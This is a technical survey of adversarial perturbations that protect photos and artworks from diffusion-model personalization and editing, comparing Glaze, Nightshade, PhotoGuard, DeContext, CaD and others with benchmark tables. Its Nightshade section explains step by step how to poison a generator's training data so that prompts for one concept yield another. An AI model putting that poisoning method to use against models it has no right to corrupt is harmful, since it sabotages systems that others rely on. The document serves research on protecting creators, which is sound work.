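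MetaCloak, from Yixin Liu's group (2024), optimizes a perturbation to work against every model in a pool of surrogates, an approach related to meta-learning. It also applies random transformations to the picture during the optimization, much as EOT does.

SimAC (2024) also raises the denoising loss, but more selectively. According to *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (Ye, Chen and Wang, 2025), it chooses the timesteps used in the attack and takes account of the frequencies in the image, meaning its coarse and fine detail. The choice of timesteps may matter because the sign step ignores the size of the slopes. Where ᾱₜ = 0.01, the noised latent contains only a tenth of the original latent, so the slopes depend mostly on the random noise, yet such a draw moves the pixels just as far as a more informative one.

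### Steering the training toward another face

*Targeted Data Protection for Diffusion Model by Matching Training Trajectory* (Lee, Koo and colleagues, December 2025) included the training steps in the gradient calculation. It also changed the goal, which was now to make a model trained on Alice's protected photographs generate convincing pictures of Bob.

Their method, TAFAP, begins by training a LoRA on Bob's photographs and saving its weights after every step. The protector then picks one of these saved states at random, Wᵢ, and continues the training from there for eight steps on Alice's protected photographs. This produces weights W′, which the method compares with the weights that Bob's photographs had produced eight steps later:

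distance = ‖W′ − Wᵢ₊₈‖² / ‖Wᵢ₊₈ − Wᵢ‖²

The distance is 0 if training on Alice's photographs produces exactly the same weights as training on Bob's did, and 1 if it leaves the weights unchanged. Backpropagation through the eight training steps gives the slope of this distance with respect to each of Alice's pixels. The method then takes signed steps and clips the changes to the budget, as before. Lee and colleagues multiply the distance by 100, which keeps tiny slopes from being rounded to zero without changing their signs.

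They used Stable Diffusion v1.4, a budget of 12.75/255 and 12 photographs per person from CelebA-HQ and VGGFace2, two collections of celebrity and other public faces. The table shows how similar the generated faces were to each person, according to a face-recognition network:

| Protection | Similarity to the protected person | Similarity to the target person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.536 | 0.042 |
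| Anti-DreamBooth, targeted version | 0.226 | 0.147 |
| Mist, encoder target only | 0.368 | 0.108 |
| ACE, a targeted successor to Mist | 0.405 | 0.177 |
| TAFAP | 0.202 | 0.393 |

TAFAP's advantage is in redirecting the pictures to a second person. For an owner who only wants to disappear from the pictures, it does little better than the targeted version of Anti-DreamBooth, which reaches 0.226 by distorting the faces. A face detector found no face in 13 percent of Anti-DreamBooth's pictures but found one in every TAFAP picture. The comparison also puts Mist and ACE at a disadvantage, because Lee and colleagues used only the targeted parts of the two methods' objectives, and those parts were designed to spoil pictures, not to produce a second person.

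TAFAP also requires a lot of computation. The optimization runs for 2,000 rounds, so it simulates at least 16,000 training steps, and it must store the details of eight at a time for backpropagation. But it simulates only eight steps ahead at a time, while a personalization run takes 1,000. TAFAP also needs photographs of a second person, who may not want a stranger's model to produce convincing pictures of them.

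### Eight methods under one protocol

Papers on protection tend to use their own pictures, budgets and training settings, so their numbers are hard to compare. Ye and colleagues ran eight methods on the same 50 people from VGGFace2 and 50 groups of artworks from WikiArt, with four protected pictures in each group and DreamBooth as the personalization method. These are the FIDs for faces, where higher means more disruption and unprotected pictures score 283:

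| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 270 | 330 | 403 |
| Anti-DreamBooth (ASPL) | 289 | 339 | 417 |
| Anti-DreamBooth (FSGM) | 280 | 313 | 362 |
| MetaCloak | 275 | 373 | 449 |
| Mist | 285 | 376 | 439 |
| PhotoGuard | 266 | 355 | 422 |
| SDS, from Xue's team | 277 | 367 | 443 |
| SimAC | 324 | 356 | 393 |

At 4/255, only SimAC clearly disrupts the results, and five of the eight methods score below the unprotected pictures. At 16/255, MetaCloak has the highest FID and SimAC the second lowest. The ranking of methods at one budget is therefore a poor predictor of their ranking at another.

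Methods with the same budget can also differ in how visible their changes are. Ye and colleagues measured visible change with LPIPS, a distance between network features that agrees fairly well with human judgments. At a budget of 4/255, LPIPS was 0.064 for MetaCloak and 0.121 for ASPL. They praise SimAC as hard to see at low budgets, but its LPIPS at 4/255 was 0.089, higher than for five of the other seven methods.

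The measures of picture quality also give conflicting results. BRISQUE estimates quality from the statistics of natural images. The pictures from AdvDM and both versions of Anti-DreamBooth have better BRISQUE scores than the unprotected ones at every budget, but their FID gets much worse at 8/255 and above. None of the measures uses face recognition, so the study doesn't establish whether the pictures still show the right person. Its FID for unprotected faces is 283 in one table but 200 in another, a difference about as large as many of the effects.

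Park and colleagues did measure identity, on 20 people from CelebA-HQ at 12/255, with LoRA in place of DreamBooth. They also recorded the time to protect one picture on a fast graphics card, including any preparation for each person:

| Method | Time per picture | Face score |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 0.443 |
| PhotoGuard | 4.3 s | 0.151 |
| Mist | 11.3 s | 0.152 |
| AdvDM | 11.1 s | 0.345 |
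| Anti-DreamBooth | 92.4 s | 0.311 |
| MetaCloak | 1,667 s | 0.331 |

In Park's comparison, MetaCloak is one of the weaker methods, although it ranked first in Ye's at the same budget of 12/255. PhotoGuard, which was designed to prevent editing, does better than three methods designed to prevent personalization. Mist's added denoising loss makes almost no difference to its score. A likely explanation is that LoRA, like DreamBooth, leaves the encoder unchanged, so a displaced latent stays displaced throughout training. But Park's team tested only one personalization recipe and compared these methods with their own, so the ranking may not hold under other conditions.

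### The cost of a separate optimization for every picture

All the methods in these comparisons start from scratch for each picture. Ahn, Yoo and colleagues (2024) measured how long this takes on a laptop-class processor, without a powerful graphics card, in *Nearly Zero-Cost Protection Against Mimicry by Personalized Diffusion Models*. PhotoGuard took about 6 minutes for one picture of 512 by 512 pixels, Mist took 24 minutes and Anti-DreamBooth took 2 hours. At that rate, Mist would need 80 hours to process an illustrator's 200 pictures.

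The alternative that needs the least computation is a universal perturbation, a single pattern computed in advance and added to every picture. In Ahn's test it reached an FID of 208, compared with 228 for PGD run on each picture. A single pattern can't suit both a detailed landscape and a cartoon with flat colors.

Their tool, FastProtect, instead chooses from a small set of perturbations trained in advance. The team sorts a collection of pictures into four groups with similar latents and trains one perturbation for each group, plus a global one for all the pictures. The group and global perturbations each get half of the budget, so their sum stays within it. The training pulls latents toward a target image, as PhotoGuard does, but uses Adam, a common optimizer for neural networks, instead of PGD. The team repeats this for three target patterns, from sparse to densely repeated. To protect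 a new picture, the program encodes it, picks the target and group that suit its latent, and adds the corresponding group and global perturbations. It then weakens them in areas where LPIPS indicates that people would notice the change.

This takes 2.9 seconds per picture on the same processor, or about ten minutes for the illustrator's 200 pictures, and 0.04 seconds per picture on a data-center graphics card. Averaging the four perturbations gave an FID of 215, while selecting the one for the right group gave 226, almost level with PGD. Adding a loss on the encoder's inner layers and choosing the target raised the FID to 239.

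When Ahn's team started PGD from FastProtect's output, the protection became much stronger within 25 steps. Starting from the original picture, PGD needed 100 steps to match FastProtect's output at a similar level of visibility.

### PGD as the teacher

Park and colleagues also shift computation to a preparation stage, but they train a network to produce a new perturbation for each picture. The network, called PDM (protective diffusion model), is a small diffusion model with 36 million weights that generates perturbations instead of pictures.

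They trained the network on examples of good perturbations made with PGD. They ran PGD on 5,000 faces and 5,000 artworks at a budget of 12/255, with 50 to 250 steps per picture and step sizes from 0.5/255 to 2/255. They varied the settings so that the network would learn a range of good perturbations for each picture rather than one fixed answer.

The PGD runs did not simply raise the denoising loss. Write r for the denoiser's error on a protected picture, η̂ − η, and r_target for its average error on a fixed target image. The objective is the length of r along the target direction:

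choose δ to maximize (r · r_target) / ‖r_target‖

If the target direction is (1, 0), an error of (3, 4) scores 3 and an error of (4, 0) scores 4, so the method selects the second even though its squared size is smaller (16 versus 25). The reasoning is that the model learns to compensate for its errors during personalization. These errors add up to a consistent bias only if they share a direction across pictures, and that bias then appears in everything the model generates.

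The results support this explanation. In the same test, the new objective raised the error less than AdvDM's did (to 52.1 rather than 57.4) but lowered the face score further (to 0.069 rather than 0.346). Both used the same PGD loop, so the improvement came from the objective.

After the network had been trained to imitate PGD, it still protected pictures less well than PGD did. Faces generated from its protected pictures had a similarity of 0.171 to the real person, against 0.128 with PGD. Park and colleagues then trained the network further on the objective itself, using its own perturbations, and the similarity fell to 0.118. The final network's face score was 0.070, almost the same as its teacher's 0.069, and it protects a picture in about one second, compared with ten for the teacher. An earlier generator called RID takes a single pass and 0.26 seconds, but its face score in Park's larger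 comparison was 0.362, against 0.061 for PDM.

PDM's perturbations are somewhat more visible than those of the other methods at the same budget. When the team scaled them down until they were less visible than PhotoGuard's, as measured by LPIPS, the face score was 0.084, still well below PhotoGuard's 0.151.

The preparation took about 34 hours of graphics-card time, half of it for the PGD examples. The network saves nine seconds per picture, so it makes up for the preparation time after roughly 13,000 pictures. That is far more than most people own, but a small number for a website that protects its users' uploads. The network also inherits the teacher's assumptions. It was trained with only one generator, Stable Diffusion v1.5, and the scores above come from personalizing that same generator.

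## Protecting a style or a concept: Glaze and Nightshade

An illustrator whose pictures are in a training set may not mind a model learning to draw castles from them, as long as it doesn't draw them in her style. Attacks on the encoder or the denoising loss don't distinguish between subject and style, because they disturb the picture in whatever way works best. In *Glaze*, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) consider this wasteful. Their tool, from the University of Chicago group behind Fawkes, is designed to change only what a generator learns about an artist's style.

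### The case for moving only the style

The Glaze paper's argument starts from face recognition. A recognition network keeps what identifies a person and discards most of the rest, so a small perturbation can move a face a long way in the network's feature space. A generator has to rebuild the whole picture from its features, so they also record the objects, their positions and the colors, and moving all of that by the same distance takes a larger change to the pixels. But the artist only needs to move the features that record style. If a model learns to draw an artist's castles but can't reproduce the brushwork, the protection has worked, so the perturbation doesn't need to change how the model sees the castles.

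Style is hard to isolate because nobody has a formula for it. Impressionism probably depends more on color and cubism more on shape, and one style can take different forms in different pictures. Shan and colleagues avoid the need for a formula by using style transfer, in which a generator repaints a picture in another style and roughly keeps its content. If the original shows a castle, the copy shows the same castle in the same place, so the features of the two pictures differ mainly in style. A perturbation that moves the original's features toward the copy's should therefore mostly change the features related to style.

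The team tested this against three earlier methods, using the same feature extractor and the same level of visible change for each. Artists judged the protection successful in 41.0 percent of ratings for Fawkes, the best of the three, and in more than 93 percent for Glaze. The adapted Fawkes pulled each picture toward a random work by another artist, which differed in content as well as style. The comparison is therefore close to a direct test of the argument, although the team adapted the earlier methods themselves.

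### How Glaze computes a perturbation

Glaze chooses a target style from 1,119 candidates, which the team collected using the names of artists and genres in WikiArt. It averages the features of a few pictures in each style and compares each average with that of the user's own work. It then picks one style at random from those between the 50th and 75th percentile of distance. A style too close to the user's own might give no protection, because many people can't tell an impressionist painting from a Fauvist one. The team also advises artists to keep one target for all their pictures, presumably because changes in the same direction reinforce each other during training.

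Stable Diffusion then repaints the artwork x in the target style, which gives a copy x_T. The last stage is the optimization:

choose δ to minimize ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x_T)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x, x + δ) − p, 0)

Here Φ is the feature extractor, p is the amount of visible change allowed, normally 0.05, and α is the weight of the penalty for exceeding it. The first term has the same form as PhotoGuard's encoder attack, with the repainted copy in place of the gray image.

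Richard Zhang's group introduced LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, in 2018. A program passes both pictures through a network trained on images and compares the activations, a and a′, at several layers:

LPIPS(x, x′) = sum over layers of the average over positions of ‖w · (a − a′)‖²

The program first scales the activations at each position to a common length. Researchers fitted the weights w, one for each channel of a layer, to the choices of people who saw an image patch with two distorted versions and picked the one that looked closer to the original. LPIPS can therefore treat two changes of the same L∞ size differently, for example when one falls on a clear sky and the other on foliage. It is still a network's estimate of what people notice, so an optimizer might find changes that are more visible than their LPIPS score suggests.

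Glaze uses the Adam optimizer with a penalty and never projects the image onto a budget, so it is not a form of PGD, although it is often described as one. Carlini and Wagner's attack is outside the PGD family for the same reason. Like PGD, Glaze computes gradients with respect to the pixels through a fixed network and takes repeated steps, 500 in total. With p = 0.05, a perturbation with an LPIPS of 0.04 adds no penalty, while one at 0.07 adds 0.02α to the objective. The optimizer can still settle on the larger perturbation if it moves the features close enough to the target to offset the penalty. The value 0.05 is therefore a soft limit, and a single pixel may change by any amount. This limit has no equivalent on the 0 to 255 scale, so a fair comparison with an L∞ method has to match the visible change rather than the budget.

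One picture takes an average of 1.2 minutes on a graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor.

### What the 93 percent measures

Shan and colleagues tested Glaze on the styles of 4 current and 195 historical artists. The current artists each supplied 26 to 34 private works, which the team checked against public training sets. For each historical artist, such as Monet, the team sampled 30 works from WikiArt. The historical styles are harder to protect because the generators were already trained on them.

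Acting as the unauthorized user, the team captioned an artist's pictures by computer, added the artist's name to each caption, and trained a generator on 80 percent of the works for 3,000 steps. They then used the captions of the remaining 20 percent as prompts for new pictures. The generators were Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DALL·E-mega, an open model based on OpenAI's first DALL·E.

The first survey had 1,156 artists, and 151 of them took part in a longer follow-up. For each imitation attempt, a participant saw four generated pictures next to four originals by the imitated artist, then rated Glaze's protection on a five-point scale from "not successful at all" to "very successful". The main result is the percentage who chose one of the top two answers. The attempts covered 13 of the imitated artists, the 4 current ones and 9 historical ones, under 23 sets of conditions. Each participant rated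 a random selection, and each attempt received at least ten ratings.

| Generator | Artists | Judged protected without Glaze | Judged protected with Glaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Current | 4.6% | 94.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Historical | 4.2% | 93.3% |
| DALL·E-mega | Current | 31.9% | 97.4% |
| DALL·E-mega | Historical | 29.8% | 96.8% |

The 93 percent is thus a share of opinions about 13 artists' styles, not the share of artworks or surveyed artists that would be safe. The column without Glaze is a valuable control because it shows that the participants didn't simply approve of everything. It also shows that "protected" can mean that the imitation was poor. DALL·E-mega produces weaker pictures, and about 30 percent of ratings called the artist protected even without Glaze.

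For all 199 artists, the team used CLIP to classify the genre of each imitation. They counted an imitation as a failure if the artist's genre was not among CLIP's three most likely genres. With Glaze, at least 96 percent of imitations failed, compared with 1 to 6 percent without it. A genre is much broader than a personal style, so an imitation can pass this test and still look nothing like the artist's work.

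Artists often can't protect all their work, because older pictures are already online. When only a quarter of the training pictures had the perturbation, the protection still had a success rate of 87.2 percent, based on artists' ratings. But the team lists protecting established artists as a limitation, since someone can imitate them from old works alone.

More visible perturbations helped only a little. Raising p from 0.05 to 0.2 increased the rated success on Stable Diffusion from 93.3 to 96.1 percent, but the share of artists willing to post the altered picture fell from over 92 to about 33 percent. Those who would still post it seem to have taken the threat seriously, since they could clearly see the changes. Many artists already posted their work with watermarks or at low resolution.

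### Nightshade and the meaning of a prompt

Glaze is meant to stop someone from training a local copy of a generator on one artist's pictures. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) targets the company that trains the generator itself. Its poisoning attack tries to make the model draw a cat whenever anyone asks for a dog. The attack doesn't shield any particular picture or artist. The team proposes it as a deterrent against companies that ignore requests not to use certain images.

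Such an attack only has to outweigh the training pictures for one concept, which are a small fraction of the hundreds of millions a model is trained on. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned images, about 0.1 percent of the captions contain "dog" and 0.04 percent contain "fantasy".

The crude way to do this is to post pictures of cats with captions about dogs. In the team's tests, this took 500 to 1,000 pictures per concept, and a program that checks whether captions match their images caught 89 percent of them. Nightshade reduces the number and hides the mismatch:

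1. From a set of captioned pictures, it selects captions that concentrate on the word "dog", as measured by the generator's text encoder.
2. It asks an open generator for "a photo of a cat" and uses the results as anchor images.
3. It takes the real dog photographs that belong to the captions and perturbs each one until its features resemble those of a cat anchor.

A person still sees a correctly captioned dog, but the generator in training receives the features of a cat. Ordinary dog pictures vary so much that their effects on the weights partly cancel. The anchors are all typical cats, so the poisoned pictures push the weights in a consistent direction. Park's team later used a similar idea when they aligned the denoiser's errors across pictures. Glaze's perturbations are much weaker poison and needed about 800 pictures, which makes sense because their target is the same dog in another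 style.

The optimization in the third step has the same form as Glaze's, with an LPIPS limit of 0.07 and 500 steps of Adam, so Nightshade doesn't use PGD either. Each picture takes about 94 seconds on a graphics card.

Shan and colleagues attacked 121 concepts, 91 of them objects and 30 art styles. They trained one latent diffusion model from scratch on a million captioned pictures. They also continued training three finished models, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, on 100,000 new pictures each. In the main tests, the attacker had the clean version of the model under attack. They used CLIP to check whether the results showed the requested concept, and 185 people rated how well the prompt described them. Fifty poisoned pictures led to a success rate of 70 to 80 percent, and 200 raised it above 84 percent. On Stable Diffusion XL, 100 were enough for a success rate of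 85 percent, measured with CLIP.

These small numbers depend on the size of the update. The finished models had learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related pictures out of about 600 million. At that rate, an update of 100,000 pictures contains about 160 clean ones for the concept, so 100 poisoned pictures are a large minority. In the model trained from scratch, the attack needed about 2 poisoned pictures for every 100 clean ones related to the concept, and the number of poisoned pictures needed rose in proportion as the team added clean ones. The team did not train a full-scale model from scratch, but if the ratio held at that scale, poisoning a concept with 986,000 clean pictures would take about 20,000 poisoned ones.

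The damage spread to related words, so a user can't avoid the poison by choosing a synonym. With 200 poisoned pictures for one concept, the success rate was 96 percent for the concept itself, 94 percent for its closest neighbors, such as "puppy" for "dog", and 5 percent for distant concepts. A model that had received 500 poisoned pictures still failed 84 percent of the time after further training on 200,000 clean ones.

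When the team poisoned 250 concepts at once in Stable Diffusion XL, the model's pictures became worse for all prompts, and FID rose from 15.0 to 39.6. The attack used 25,000 poisoned pictures, a quarter of the number of clean pictures in a standard update.

### The structure of the perturbations

A perturbation designed to imitate the features of another picture should look different from random noise. Martin, Chan and Ma examined this in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (December 2025). They made four versions of each of nine pictures: clean, protected with Glaze, treated with Nightshade, and treated with Nightshade followed by Glaze. They passed all 36 through LightShed, a tool that detects and removes such perturbations, and inspected its inner layers.

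In a two-dimensional map of LightShed's features, the four versions of each picture (clean, Glaze, Nightshade and both) stayed together. Within each group, the Nightshade versions separated from the clean ones, and the versions with both treatments lay with the Glaze versions, so the last treatment applied seemed to determine the position. The perturbations caused the strongest reactions in the second and third layers and almost none in the fourth and fifth. Martin and colleagues conclude that the tools distort a picture's features without changing its meaning.

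The data don't fully support that conclusion, because the features come from LightShed's detector, while Glaze and Nightshade were designed to shift features in a generator. A dog photograph altered by Nightshade may stay close to the original in the detector's features and still be close to a cat in Stable Diffusion's, which is Nightshade's purpose.

For a second line of evidence, which uses no network, the team compared the frequencies in clean and protected versions, drawing on a further 42 illustrations and 3D renderings. The perturbations changed the energy mainly along the directions that already dominated the picture. In a picture of a building with strong vertical and horizontal edges, for example, the changes would follow those edges. The LPIPS penalty may contribute to this if it is lower for changes where the picture already has detail.

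The third test is less convincing. The researchers blacked out one square of the clean picture at a time and measured the average difference between the result and the protected picture. They took a large difference to mean that the perturbation depends on that square's content. But the protected picture is nearly identical to the clean one, so blacking out a bright square produces a large difference whatever the perturbation looks like.

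*A Mechanistic Analysis of Training-Time Image Protection in Diffusion Models*, a shorter workshop version by Martin, Chan and Ma, also reports that LightShed flagged 50.0 percent of the pictures with Glaze, 93.8 percent of those with Nightshade and all the pictures with both. Applying both tools therefore makes the protection easier to detect. LightShed also flagged plain Gaussian noise 77.1 percent of the time, so a detection doesn't necessarily mean that it has recognized one of the tools.

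### From one artwork to the next

The evaluations of Glaze and Nightshade report averages over many pictures. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, asked how much protection differs between individual works. They protected 300 artworks with six methods at nine budgets, from 2/255 to 18/255, and trained a separate LoRA on each protected picture. The methods included AdvDM and PhotoGuard but neither Glaze nor Nightshade, and all six were run with PGD on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

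Their protection score compares three similarities to the original style. S_o is the similarity of pictures from a model trained on the clean artwork, S_p that of pictures from a model trained on the protected one, and S_b that of pictures from the generator before any training:

score = (S_o − S_p) / (S_o − S_b), limited to the range from 0 to 1

If the three similarities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 0.5, so protection has prevented half of what the model would have learned about the style.

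Under the same method and budget, scores varied 1.6 to 1.9 times as much between artworks as between repeated training runs with different random seeds. Differences in visibility explain little of this, because the spread shrank by only 10 to 19 percent when the team compared artworks at the same LPIPS. In one pair with similar LPIPS and texture, one artwork scored 0.95 and the other 0.02. Glaze's fixed LPIPS limit would therefore probably not equalize the scores, although the study didn't test this directly.

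An artwork that was hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others. Works with complex texture were harder on average, as were images from a collection with more flat designs and modern digital art, but no single property distinguished the hard artworks from the easy ones. The results also weaken Glaze's argument for isolating style, because the two methods that protected the most artworks by one measure of style similarity, AdvDM and ACE, don't try to separate style from content. They may stop imitators by damaging the whole picture.

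Difficulty depends largely on the artwork, so a tool can estimate it in advance. Kang and colleagues trained a small model on measurements of the artwork, the progress of the PGD run, and the outputs of unmodified networks on the protected picture. The model needs about 12 percent of the computation of a personalization run. Its typical error in predicting the style score was 0.166, compared with 0.153 for an actual trial run and 0.213 for a guess based only on the method's average. Of the artworks it predicted to be adequately protected, 12.8 percent were not. With an actual trial run, this share was still 9.5 percent, because a second run with another seed can turn out differently.

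Their tool, PATINA, uses one short trial protection to predict the result of every method and budget, then picks the smallest budget that should be enough. At the same average visibility, PATINA left 3.8 percent of artworks below the team's threshold, compared with 17.8 percent for a single setting used for everyone. Among the hardest quarter of artworks, the figures were 3.0 percent for PATINA and 48.4 percent for the single setting.

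An average success rate can hide this kind of failure. If eight of the nine historical artists in the Glaze survey had a rate of 100 percent and the ninth had 40 percent, the average would be 93.3 percent. The ninth artist would have no way of knowing their own rate was lower, and might post more freely because of the published figure. Other artists' work is altered more than protection requires. At one common setting in Kang's test, the perturbation was about twice as visible on the easier half of the artworks as on the harder half.

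An artwork that passes may still be unsafe, because five raters set the threshold at the point where about half of the generated pictures had lost the style or become too distorted to use. An imitator can keep the other half. A stricter threshold leaves only about a fifth of the pictures usable. At that threshold, and with more visible perturbations, the single setting failed for 34.5 percent of artworks and PATINA for 22.8 percent.

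## When the protected image meets a different model

A protector computes a perturbation on one generator, but the unauthorized user may run another, perhaps one that didn't exist when the photograph went online. The protection then works only if the perturbation transfers, meaning that it also disrupts the second generator.

### What classifiers share and generators may not

Perturbations often, but not always, transfer between classifiers. Ilyas's team showed that they transfer because the networks learn similar fragile features. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tests transfer between the image encoders of systems that answer questions about pictures. At 4/255, PGD perturbations computed on an ordinary encoder transferred poorly to encoders hardened against attack, while those from one hardened encoder transferred better to another.

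Generators have less in common. PhotoGuard's encoder attack moves a photograph's latent toward that of a gray image, but each family of models has its own latent space. These are the latents of a 512 by 512 picture in Stable Diffusion v1.5 and in two newer editors, FLUX.1 Kontext-dev and FIBO Edit:

| Model | Grid | Numbers per position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 64 × 64 | 4 | 16,384 |
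| FLUX.1 Kontext-dev | 64 × 64 | 16 | 65,536 |
| FIBO Edit | 32 × 32 | 48 | 49,152 |

The training objectives differ too. Stable Diffusion v1.5 is trained to predict the noise η. The two editors use flow matching, which blends the latent z₀ with the noise along a straight line, (1 − σ)·z₀ + σ·η, and trains the network to predict the difference η − z₀. A perturbation that raises the noise-prediction error does not necessarily raise the flow-matching error.

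Different sizes don't rule out transfer, since adversarial examples can transfer between classifiers with different inner layers. But those classifiers have to agree on the label, whereas an encoder can arrange its latent in any way its own decoder can undo. Little in the training forces two encoders to be sensitive to the same pixel patterns.

The encoder probably matters most. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) describes a small experiment in which Anti-DreamBooth's attack was much weaker when run directly on the latents, without the encoder. If the encoder produces most of the effect, replacing it should weaken the protection more than retraining the denoiser would.

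### New weights, and then a new encoder

A newer model can differ from the surrogate in its denoiser weights, image encoder, architecture and use of the photograph. Papers often change several of these at once and report a single transfer result.

Park and colleagues protected faces on Stable Diffusion v1.5 at 12/255, then personalized two other models on the same pictures. Version 2.1 has new denoiser weights and a new text encoder, but its image encoder is essentially the old one. SDXL replaces the image encoder, the text encoders and the denoiser. A lower face score means better protection:

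| Protection | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Stable Diffusion v2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.454 | 0.662 |
| AdvDM | 0.343 | 0.367 | 0.696 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.308 | 0.338 | 0.693 |
| ACE | 0.224 | 0.313 | 0.701 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.172 | 0.191 | 0.687 |
| PDM | 0.070 | 0.076 | 0.461 |

PhotoGuard lowered the score by 58 percent on both v1.5 and v2.1, but on SDXL the score was slightly higher than without protection. PDM lowered it by 83 percent on the first two models and by 30 percent on SDXL, where every other method lost its effect. The study covers ten people, but the gap between v2.1 and SDXL is large and appears for every method.

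In other tests within the Stable Diffusion family, protection also largely survived a change of weights. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* reports only a small loss of protection when versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 are used in turn as surrogate and target. Hong and colleagues found that their attack on inversion was weaker on versions 2.0 and 2.1 than on its surrogate, version 1.4, but still disruptive. These results provide little evidence about models with a different encoder.

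### Transfer to transformers

Stable Diffusion v1.5 and SDXL use a U-Net, a convolutional network, as the denoiser. Most newer generators use a diffusion transformer, which divides the latent into patches, called tokens, and passes information between them. These models usually also use a new encoder, so tests on them rarely isolate the effect of the denoiser's architecture.

Some perturbations do seem to transfer to a different model. *BlurGuard* (2025), which shapes the frequencies of the perturbation, reports better results than PhotoGuard on every measure when perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion v1.4 at 16/255 were tested on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. *VOID* (2026) reports strong color drift and distorted content in edits by FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2 Klein. But it is easy to do better than PhotoGuard on a model where PhotoGuard hardly works, and a distorted edit may still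 show a recognizable person.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* that protection weakens substantially on editors other than the surrogate. To make protection more likely to transfer, their method, TDAE, searches for perturbations on a broad peak of the loss. Suppose one perturbation reaches a loss of 10 on a narrow peak and another reaches 8 on a broad one. A second model's peaks lie in slightly different places, so the first perturbation's loss may drop to 2 on that model, while the second's drops only to 7. To find broad peaks, TDAE computes the gradient at the current picture and again a short step away, and penalizes steep slopes.

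TDAE also alters the prompt. At regular intervals, it adjusts the prompt's numerical form until the edit of the protected picture again resembles the normal edit, then continues to optimize the picture against this harder prompt, as in adversarial training. In one example, a perturbation made on Stable Diffusion 3 stopped InstructPix2Pix from adding a lion only when TDAE was part of the optimization. But InstructPix2Pix is the older and weaker of the two editors, and an owner needs a perturbation made on an older model to work on newer, stronger ones.

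### Editors that follow instructions

A user of FLUX.1 Kontext uploads a photograph and writes an instruction such as "put this person in an office". The model starts from a canvas of pure noise and keeps the photograph as a reference throughout the edit, whereas older editing methods start from a noised version of the photograph. At 512 by 512 pixels, the transformer processes 512 text tokens, 1,024 canvas tokens and 1,024 photograph tokens together. In each attention layer, every canvas token takes in information from all the tokens in proportion to weights that sum to 1.

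In *DeContext as Defense*, Shen, Cui and Yang (2025) first tried the usual approach on this model, using PGD to raise its flow-matching loss. With this baseline, which they call Diff-PGD, the edits had a mild blur and odd lighting, but the face remained clear. They then manually set the model's attention from canvas to photograph to zero, and the output followed the prompt without using the photograph.

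Their method, DeContext, seeks a perturbation with the same effect. Let r be the average attention weight that canvas tokens place on photograph tokens:

choose δ to maximize 1 − r, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Each of the 800 steps draws one of 60 editing instructions, fresh noise and a timestep from the noisiest part of the process, where the photograph has the most influence. The researchers also restrict the loss to the early and middle layers, where r is highest. They report that face recognition accuracy on the edited images fell by more than 70 percent. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.1, which is 12.75 on the 0 to 255 scale if pixel values run from −1 to 1, and 25.5 if they run from 0 to 1.

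### Making the editor copy the photograph

Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Copying as Defense* that hiding the photograph from the editor does not stop it from carrying out the instruction. Suppose a canvas token gives 0.2 of its weight to the text, 0.5 to the canvas and 0.3 to the photograph. If the photograph's share is removed and the other two are rescaled to sum to 1, the text gets 0.29 and the canvas 0.71, so the instruction has more influence. The editor may then produce the requested scene with a different person in it.

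DeContext's average can also fall without protecting the face. In one full-body photograph, the face covered only 49 of the 1,024 tokens. An optimizer can lower the average through the background tokens while the canvas still uses information from the face.

The team tried the opposite by hand, moving all the canvas tokens' attention to the photograph in the early layers. As they included more layers, the output changed from an edit to a copy of the photograph. When the reference was a plain black picture, forcing attention to it produced a black image. With attention to it removed, the model still produced a new image that followed the instruction.

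Their method, CaD, looks for a perturbation that causes this copying. If m is the weight that one canvas token places on the photograph,

choose δ to minimize the average over canvas tokens of (1 − m)²

Squaring directs the optimization toward tokens that still depend on something else, because the slope for a token with m = 0.1 is nine times as steep as for one with m = 0.9. Copying protects the owner because it leaves the text no weight to change the picture. The method doesn't have to guess the instruction, so it runs with an empty prompt. It uses only the first ten layers of FLUX.1 Kontext and the first four of FIBO Edit, so it can skip the rest of each model.

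To compare the losses fairly, the team ran four methods with the same PGD procedure at 12/255, CaD for 1,000 steps and the others for 800. The pictures were 20 portraits and 30 synthetic full-body photographs, with 15 instructions for each. A vision-language model counted an edit as successful only if it made the requested change, preserved the person and everything else, and had no major flaws. These are the shares of successful edits:

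| Protection | FLUX.1 Kontext, portraits | FLUX.1 Kontext, full body | FIBO Edit, portraits | FIBO Edit, full body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 81.6% | 80.0% | 81.8% |
| PhotoGuard | 78.0% | 81.8% | 82.3% | 81.3% |
| Diff-PGD | 52.0% | 44.2% | 52.7% | 47.6% |
| DeContext | 21.0% | 24.9% | 59.7% | 66.4% |
| CaD | 16.0% | 5.1% | 18.3% | 56.4% |

For the PhotoGuard row, the team computed each perturbation on the encoder of the editor under test, so none had to transfer to a different model. The edits still succeeded about as often as without protection. PhotoGuard's old objective was therefore a poor fit for the new way these editors use the photograph.

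CaD did best in three of the four tests. In the fourth, which used full-body photographs in FIBO Edit, more than half of the edits still succeeded on images protected with CaD, and Diff-PGD was more effective. DeContext worked much better on FLUX.1 Kontext, the editor it was designed for, than on FIBO Edit.

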